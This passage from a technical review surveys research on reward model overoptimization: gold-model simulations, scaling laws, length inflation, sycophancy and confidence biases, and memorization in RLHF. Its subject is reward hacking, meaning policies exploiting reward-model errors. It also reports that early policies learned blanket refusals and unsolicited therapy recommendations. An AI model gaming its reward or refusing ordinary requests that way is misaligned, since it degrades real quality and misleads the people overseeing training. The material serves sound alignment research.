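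But the new benchmark also has harder questions and three wrong answers per question instead of one, so the 20-point drop doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. A reward model that ranks 93% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four answers only 80% of the time if its errors were independent (0.93³ = 0.80). That would account for 13 of the 20 points. Errors on the same question tend to occur together, though, so the real effect of the extra wrong answers is smaller.

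The scores by domain also suggest that difficulty matters more than new prompts. Malik and colleagues took the prompts for four domains from the same kind of real user requests. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested, scored as follows:

| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Focus (spotting off-topic answers) | 91.7 |
| Factuality | 76.7 |
| Math | 67.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 37.5 |

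If new prompts were the main problem, the score for Focus should be low too. A better test would compare familiar and unfamiliar prompts of equal difficulty, each with the same number of answers.

Testing reward models on a second dataset can reveal differences in generalization that a held-out set misses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models on 90% of the Skywork comparisons and tested them on the other 10%. The paper's method, temporally coherent reward modeling, also trains the score partway through an answer to predict the final score. With a 32-billion-parameter model, ordinary training reached 93.5% accuracy on the held-out pairs and the new method reached 93.6%. On RewardBench 2, however, the new method did consistently better at larger model sizes, especially on safety and focus.

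The format of a test question can affect a reward model's score as much as the content does. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of moral judgments, using a template very different from the chats that reward models train on. The models' scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.89. With a different template, all five scored at least 0.96 on the same kind of pairs. A low score on an unusual test may reflect the unfamiliar format rather than an inability to tell the answers apart.

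### When people share the preference

Rewarding a feature is an error only to the extent that the reward model favors it more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues' study measures this difference most directly of those that varied a feature, because people and reward models judged the same edited pairs. Zhu, Tan and colleagues also compared reward models with people, but only through each language model's overall rating. Movva and colleagues measured what people chose, but not how much more strongly a reward model favored the same features.

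Wang and colleagues used Claude to judge in place of people, then removed by hand any candidate features that didn't seem undesirable. This reduces false alarms but can't find biases that Claude shares with the reward model, because the search only looks for disagreements between the two. Shared biases are plausible, since GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more agreeable answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophancy pairs about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those models are older than Wang and colleagues' judge, but the result is a reason to check an automated judge against people before using it.

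There may also be no single human preference to compare with. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM users strongly disliked it. People within one dataset also differ. Community Alignment's annotators generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% had the opposite preference. A reward model that matches the average will still favor the wrong format for those people. Movva and colleagues tried learning each annotator's preference about lists from up to 16 of their conversations. This improved predictions of the same person's other choices by only about one percentage point on a standard measure of ranking accuracy.

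## Simulations: how far a policy can be optimized on a given amount of preference data

An audit can find a feature that a reward model overrates, but it can't measure how much a policy gets worse by exploiting it. To measure that, researchers need the true reward of the policy's answers at many points during optimization, and paying people to judge that many answers is too expensive. They therefore run simulations in which a gold reward model replaces people and computes the true reward of any answer.

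### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues developed this design at OpenAI in 2022. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It scored pairs of answers from a policy, and the researchers labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled them to a variance of 1.

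One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

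The search finds the right answer early and then discards it, but the proxy reward never falls. The gold model also makes a mistake when it scores the pothole above the sponge, so a policy that learned to answer with potholes would count as an improvement in the simulation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design captures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not between the labels and what people want.

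### Two laws for the gold reward

Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. As d increases, the gold reward rises and then falls, and two formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

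The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how quickly the gains wear off. The peak is where the slope equals zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning, which gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
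| Distance at which the gold reward is back to zero | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1 at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. It is therefore hard to over-optimize by accident with best-of-n, at least with a proxy this good.

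The best-of-n law is better supported than the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning law by trying several formulas on the data, and it can't hold for very small d because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

Larger proxies produced higher peaks in gold reward. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. Because β appears in an exponent, a small reduction has a large effect. If β falls from a third of α to a quarter, the peak moves from 55 nats to about 400, and the gold reward there doubles.

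The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also about the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any faster. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they warned that the laws may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

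It isn't obvious why there should be only one peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem: as n increases, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that we rank all answers by proxy reward, and that the true reward is 0 in the bottom half, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.9th percentile, and 1 above that. The average true reward is then

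0.99^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

This is 0.93 at n = 6, 0.30 at n = 250 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. That seems true of Gao and colleagues' averages, but nothing guarantees it for every proxy.

### Less data, and a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. But α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, so the researchers gave no formula for this effect.

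Proxies of every size needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance. Beyond that, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, the larger proxies didn't need less data to start improving. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup.

*WorldPM* (2025) studied much larger models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On tests with well-defined answers, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of training data. But the benefit depended on model size. On some harder tests, such as graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more data while the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving.

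Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss will hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reach that loss through a larger network or more data. If so, developers could judge robustness from held-out comparisons alone. The researchers found what they call weak evidence for the hypothesis in the gold rewards at n = 1,000. That is only about 6 nats of optimization, and the same gold model labeled the held-out comparisons, so the test provides little evidence about long training runs or human labels.

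Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't change the gold reward that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, whatever the penalty's strength. It did raise the proxy reward at that divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The penalty's only benefit was to make training settle at a smaller KL divergence, as stopping early would. A well-chosen penalty can therefore prevent a fall in gold reward, but it doesn't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

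### Why random noise doesn't explain the fall

In Gao and colleagues' simple case, the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. This is called *regressional Goodhart*, and it works like regression to the mean, because noise usually accounts for part of a very high proxy score.

If the true reward X and the noise Z both follow normal distributions, the best prediction of the true reward from the score is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of the true reward and the score, divided by the variance of the score. The noise is independent of the true reward, so this covariance is just the variance of X. With everything measured from its average,

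expected true reward = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

More noise flattens the slope but can't make it negative, so noise of this kind can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues associate this flattening with α, which is lower than the corresponding slope for the proxy reward. They attribute β, and therefore the fall in true reward, mostly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers.

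The argument depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied independent errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a huge error rather than an excellent answer. The paper proved that, under some further conditions, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the expected true reward back to where it started. With light-tailed independent errors, the expected true reward keeps growing for as long as better answers exist.

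Independent noise can cause a policy's quality to fall, but not below its starting level. With such noise, a better answer is always at least as likely to reach a given score, so selecting for high scores can't favor worse answers. If a policy ends up worse than it started, the errors must depend on the answer.

Heavy tails don't seem to be common in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for strings of tokens with abnormally high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would need 13 nats of KL divergence to raise its average score by about 0.03. Heavy-tailed noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall that Gao and colleagues saw, although Kwa and colleagues tested only two reward models.

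### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

The missing formula for the amount of data is the subject of *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). They propose that the gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, in nats. If K is small, the amount of optimization limits the gain. If K is large, the data do.

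Their theory uses a simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing any rewards, and the policy then picks a relevant answer using the results. Aouad and colleagues proved that, whatever method the policy uses,

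gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof establishes the two limits separately.

*The limit from KL divergence.* A policy that picks answers without knowing their rewards has an average gain of zero. A standard inequality restricts how far an average can move between two distributions with a KL divergence of K. Here it implies that for any positive number t,

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

The last term comes from the normal distribution of rewards. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the limit tightest, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) had already proved a square-root limit of this kind for rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

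*The limit from data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. Of the 2M answers, about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. At best, the policy learns the exact rewards of these answers and picks the highest. On average, the highest of N independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Picking an answer outside the data counts as one more option, with a gain of zero, so N is 1 + 2pM, which gives the second limit.

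The gains come slowly because exceptional answers are rare. On average, the best of 100 draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a case that comes close to the ceiling. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking of those answers. A policy that picks the best relevant answer then gets within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. With noisy labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins works nearly as well.

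By the theorem's leading term, the ceiling rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500, but log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, so the ceiling goes up by a factor of √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. Doubling the data to 600,000 would add less than 3%. The leading term ignores p, however. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt, the full formula gives an increase of 84% for the same 500-fold increase in data.

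The theorem also doesn't predict overoptimization, so developers can use it to tell when further optimization stops being useful but not when it becomes harmful. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the ceiling stays flat, and nothing in the proof implies that the gold reward falls. In the constructed case it never falls, because the proxy's score for each answer is the best possible estimate given the data.

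### How well the square-root-log law fits

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations and divided each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. Each proxy trained for one epoch on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they then found the n that gave the highest gold reward. They also reweighted the same answers by e^(score/τ), which approximates the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

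They fitted four formulas to the peak gold rewards, each with two free coefficients. The table gives the share of variance that each formula explains in some of their settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
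| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, at least in this setting, but much weaker evidence that they follow √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as √log M with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones. Statistical tests favor √log M only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M is nearly a straight line in log M, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise.

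The good fit down to 600 comparisons also leaves little room for the sharp threshold at 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

It isn't clear, though, that M drives the improvement. Every proxy was trained on 300 comparisons per prompt in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset has two prompts and allows one update, while the largest has 1,000 prompts and allows 500. The number of comparisons, the variety of prompts and the length of training all increased together. Gao and colleagues used a four-epoch control to separate the effect of data from that of training steps, and a similar control would help here.

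The experiment also doesn't match the theory very closely. Each answer appeared in only one pair, so if rewards were independent, as the theory assumes, every winner would have the same expected reward, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, no matter how many pairs there were. The proxies also had to score answers they had never seen, and under independence the comparisons would contain no information about those answers. Gold reward rose with M because the proxies could generalize from one answer to another, and the theory represents this only through the fraction p. The square-root-log law is therefore best treated as an empirical curve that the theory suggested but doesn't yet explain.

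Two other limits matter for practice. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers and trained no policy, so they did not test their proxies on the kind of unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning can produce. Their gold model is more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues', but it is still a substitute for human judgment. Aouad and colleagues name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

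### The same curve without a gold model

The rise and fall also occurs when the true reward doesn't come from another reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems for which the true reward is whether the answer is correct, and found that accuracy rose and then declined as n increased.

It also appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), where the trained policy itself defines an implicit reward:

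implicit reward = τ × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting policy's probability)

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. As the gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 judged each policy's summaries better than the ones in the dataset.

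Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, the policies often performed best after only a quarter of an epoch, so even stopping after one epoch, the usual precaution, would have been too late. The 1-billion-parameter policy deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest one held up better. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, so the win rates are not enough to choose between the two.

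Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that very different policies can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between the first two. DPO's loss is lowest when both answers have gained or lost probability by the same factor. A policy that gives each of them half the probability satisfies this, but so does one that gives nearly everything to the third answer, which no one judged. DPO training can shift probability to that answer directly, whereas a policy trained against a separate reward model has to sample an overrated answer before it can exploit it.

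The implicit reward also generalizes less well than an ordinary reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from three language models. On held-out comparisons from the same source, neither was consistently better. On other datasets, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 95% of the experiments. Its advantage averaged 3 percentage points and never exceeded 7.

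That difference carried over to policies. Lin, Seto and colleagues ran further rounds of DPO in which one of the two reward models labeled the policy's new answers. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test was 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. This was a single comparison with a 2-billion-parameter model.

### Simulations that train a policy

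More recent work with gold models has trained policies on varying amounts of data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats.

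In the fourth round, the researchers trained one proxy on only the newest comparisons and another on the comparisons from all four rounds. Using all four rounds gave clearly higher gold rewards, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Both datasets included the newest comparisons, so this is good evidence that the quantity of data matters for trained policies too. Some overoptimization remained with either dataset.

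The newest study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, casts doubt on whether held-out comparisons are enough to judge a reward model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model for creative writing on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold model then labeled comparisons for smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which picked the better of two stories either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. These judges supplied the preferences for DPO while the policy kept generating new stories.

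The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings. Within a single training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Choosing the judge with the best held-out accuracy can therefore lead to a worse policy. Because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, the study can't show that reasoning caused the difference between them.

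Judge size had a more predictable effect. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Weakening DPO's KL penalty across the range tested also raised the peak gold rating, from about 380 to 1,122 Elo points. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, if the strongly penalized policies converged before they reached their peak.

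The gold model may have influenced the main result, however. Like the immediate judges, it answered without reasoning, and it came from the same model family as the judges, so it may have shared some of the immediate judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the best stories from both kinds of policy, those trained with immediate judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained with immediate judges began with the same line. A person who read ten of these stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that sees only two at a time cannot.

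## What policies learn to exploit, in experiments and in deployed systems

Simulations with a gold model measure how much true reward a policy loses, but they don't identify which of the reward model's errors caused the loss. To find that out, researchers have compared reward models trained on different data, tracked particular features such as length, and searched trained policies for text from the preference comparisons. OpenAI has also published accounts of two unwanted behaviors that reached ChatGPT's users.

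### Errors peculiar to one half of the data

In the split-half experiment by Bai and colleagues, the reward model used to train the policy (model 1) eventually scored it higher than the model trained on the other half of the data (model 2). To see what the gap measures, we can split each score into parts:

score from model 1 = quality + shared error + model 1's own error

score from model 2 = quality + shared error + model 2's own error

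Subtracting model 2's score from model 1's removes the answers' actual quality and the errors that both models share. Training pushes the policy toward answers that model 1 overrates, but model 2 plays no part in training, so its own errors should roughly average out. The difference that remains is the reward that the policy gained from errors specific to model 1. The researchers first subtracted each model's average score on a held-out set, because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero.

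The subtraction works only if both models use the same scale. The experiment covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger reward models' scores rose more steeply as the policy improved. A gap between a large model's score and a small model's score therefore partly reflects this difference in scale.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models stay reliable through more policy training. Their best evidence comes from training policies of each size twice, once against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. The policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on a separate 52-billion-parameter model. This is a reasonable test, but the scoring model was the same size as the larger reward model used in training and presumably started from the same language model. It may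 therefore have shared some of that reward model's errors and given the policies trained against it scores that were too high.

Two details of the setup affect how far the result applies. Each reward model had only about 70,000 comparisons, so the gap probably overstates the sample-specific error of a model trained on the full dataset. Answers were also limited to 32 tokens, or about 25 words, so the policy had almost no room to pad them.

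Detecting shared errors requires people. For their final models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare, in live conversations, snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. The reward model's scores on held-out prompts predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of this discrepancy disappeared when the reward model scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, so that part came from a difference between the two sets of conversations. The rest was disagreement between the reward model and people about the same replies, which includes both shared and sample-specific errors.

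At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Because crowdworkers continued each harmlessness conversation from the *more* harmful reply, the comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few sophisticated replies to harmful requests. A blanket refusal was easy to learn and scored very well. Any random half of the data would have had the same gap, so reward models trained on separate halves would have shared the error, and the split-half test could not have caught it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training partly fixed the problem.

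### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied feature that policies exploit. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in PPO training came from longer answers. They sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide, then compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. If a policy gains reward only by writing longer answers, its overall average rises but the average within each bucket stays the same.

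They also trained policies with no reward model at all. The reward was

1 − |length / target length − 1|

which is highest when an answer has exactly the target length. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, a set of human judgments on long answers to questions, 250 for Stack, a set of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 120 for RLCD, a set of machine-labeled conversations. The win rates in the table are against the policy before PPO, according to simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models.

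| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, which is still small. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

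Even if the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, that doesn't fully explain the length reward's success. On WebGPT, when eight answers were sampled from the original policy and the longest was kept, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on the length reward averaged just 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. Without a KL penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate dropped to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other unnatural padding, so the policy has to add descriptive detail to reach the target length. If so, the learned reward models did little more than encourage longer answers, and much of the remaining improvement came from the KL penalty.

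Several changes to PPO reduced the growth in answer length, including tripling the KL penalty and removing very long answers from training. None stopped it completely, and all lowered the final reward. Some runs with a length penalty or a cutoff failed to raise the reward at all.

### Newer reward models and the cost of a length penalty

Those experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found the same growth with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues searched for biases. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. They also tested a version that multiplies each answer's reward by

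1 / (1 + 0.33 × length / average length in the group)

An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The longer answer therefore needs about 25% more reward before the reduction to end up with the same amount.

| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
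| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training roughly doubled the length of answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of difficult user requests. With rescaling, both models' scores on that test rose at least as much as with ordinary training, while their answers lengthened much less or hardly at all. This revises the pessimistic conclusion from 2023, because a policy can evidently learn something besides length from a current reward model. The evidence still depends on automated judges. It also depends heavily on the choice of test, since the same training lowered the smaller model's score on AlpacaEval but raised its score on Arena-Hard-Auto by 19 points.

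Multiplying works better than subtracting a length penalty because a bad answer, whose reward is close to zero, gains almost nothing from being short. With a subtracted penalty, a policy can raise its reward by writing less even if the content gets worse. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this happened at every penalty strength they tried.

Answers can also get longer without a reward model. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems, using a program to check the answers, its solutions to one set of problems grew from about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On a harder set, its solutions got shorter. Longer answers alone are weak evidence that a policy is exploiting a reward model's errors.

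Correcting for length can have side effects that measuring length doesn't reveal. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the same Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran 600 training steps with four random seeds at each value of λ.

| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
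|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence gives no information about whether an answer is correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

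Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy under pressure to be brief can drop its hedges and lose little reward. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 points, and overconfidence doesn't explain why the policy gave fewer correct answers. The length penalty was also very strong. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.7 points of reward, equivalent to a 94% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. Brevity itself may have caused much of the harm. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help distinguish the two explanations.

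They expected a similar connection with sycophancy. Among 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter. This suggested that a policy could become more sycophantic as its replies get shorter. But the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment, so a correlation between two features doesn't establish that penalizing one will change the other.

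The paper also includes a theorem about why such side effects are easy to miss. Most tests of a corrected reward model use a fixed set of answers, but the trained policy's behavior also depends on what the starting policy tends to write. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four cases that differ only in the starting policy and have identical scores on the fixed answers, even when the test includes the true reward. The correction works cleanly in one case, works with a side effect in another, shifts exploitation to a different feature in a third, and removes something useful in the last. These differences can be caught by training a policy or selecting answers with the corrected reward model, then measuring several features of the result. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none for which all the necessary measurements had been reported.

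One of those methods estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers from all of AlpacaEval's prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation hid an overcorrection in the comparisons that matter for training.

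### Preferences get through, but text rarely does

A reward model can memorize individual comparisons, and a policy trained against it might then reproduce them. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, using models that fill in missing code. They had Gemini Ultra write 6,554 Python examples and divided them into two sets. In the first, which had 3,562 examples, the target was a random line of code, always labeled as good. In the second, each good example contained one of 100 invented file paths with personal details, such as a person's name and a project title.

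They counted an example as memorized if the trained model nearly reproduced the target and a control model that hadn't seen the data did not. "Nearly" means that changing at most 10% of the characters would make the texts identical. This test is stricter than the measure Verhoeven and colleagues applied to reward models, which counts any change in confidence.

| How the examples entered training | Ordinary code memorized | Private file paths reproduced |
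|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through a reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, 2-billion-parameter model | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, 7-billion-parameter model | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model had clearly fitted its data, since it scored the examples labeled good high and the others low, while a reward model without that training barely separated them. But a policy trained against a reward model has to write a particular file path by chance before the score can reinforce it, whereas direct preference learning trains the policy on the text itself.

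The comparison with direct preference learning isn't perfectly controlled, because its test used Gemma models and IPO, a relative of DPO, whereas the reward-model test used Gemini Nano. The models trained with IPO also reproduced hardly any of the private file paths, so the risk from direct preference learning depends heavily on the data. The low rate for reward models is better supported, because Pappu and colleagues found similar results with larger models, another code dataset and two datasets of ordinary language.

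With a weak KL penalty, the policy responded to every prompt with the single character "#", which begins a comment in Python. Between 40% and 50% of the lines in the ordinary code were comments, and every target line from that set had a positive label, so the reward model had probably learned to give comments high scores. The policy exploited this general tendency without reproducing any particular comment. When the researchers removed the ordinary code from the reward model's training data and kept the weak penalty, the policy still didn't reproduce the private file paths.

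Policies also kept much of what they had memorized before reinforcement learning. Of 319 pieces of ordinary code that a model had memorized in fine-tuning, 43% to 47% survived reinforcement learning, whatever the KL penalty. The penalty made more difference for private file paths, which the fine-tuned model reproduced in 55% of completions. After reinforcement learning, that rate was unchanged with a strong penalty but fell to 13% with a weak one. Memorized text in a finished model may therefore have come from fine-tuning rather than from the reward model's comparisons.

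*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) later showed that the special markers separating turns in a chat can prompt an open model to produce data from its final stages of training. The markers work because they first appear in those stages. But the study concerns fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so it doesn't contradict the finding about reward models.

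### Exploits that work on every question

A reward model's error is more useful to a policy if the same trick exploits it on many prompts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy to solve math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge read each solution and decided eight times whether the final answer was correct, and the average verdict was the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

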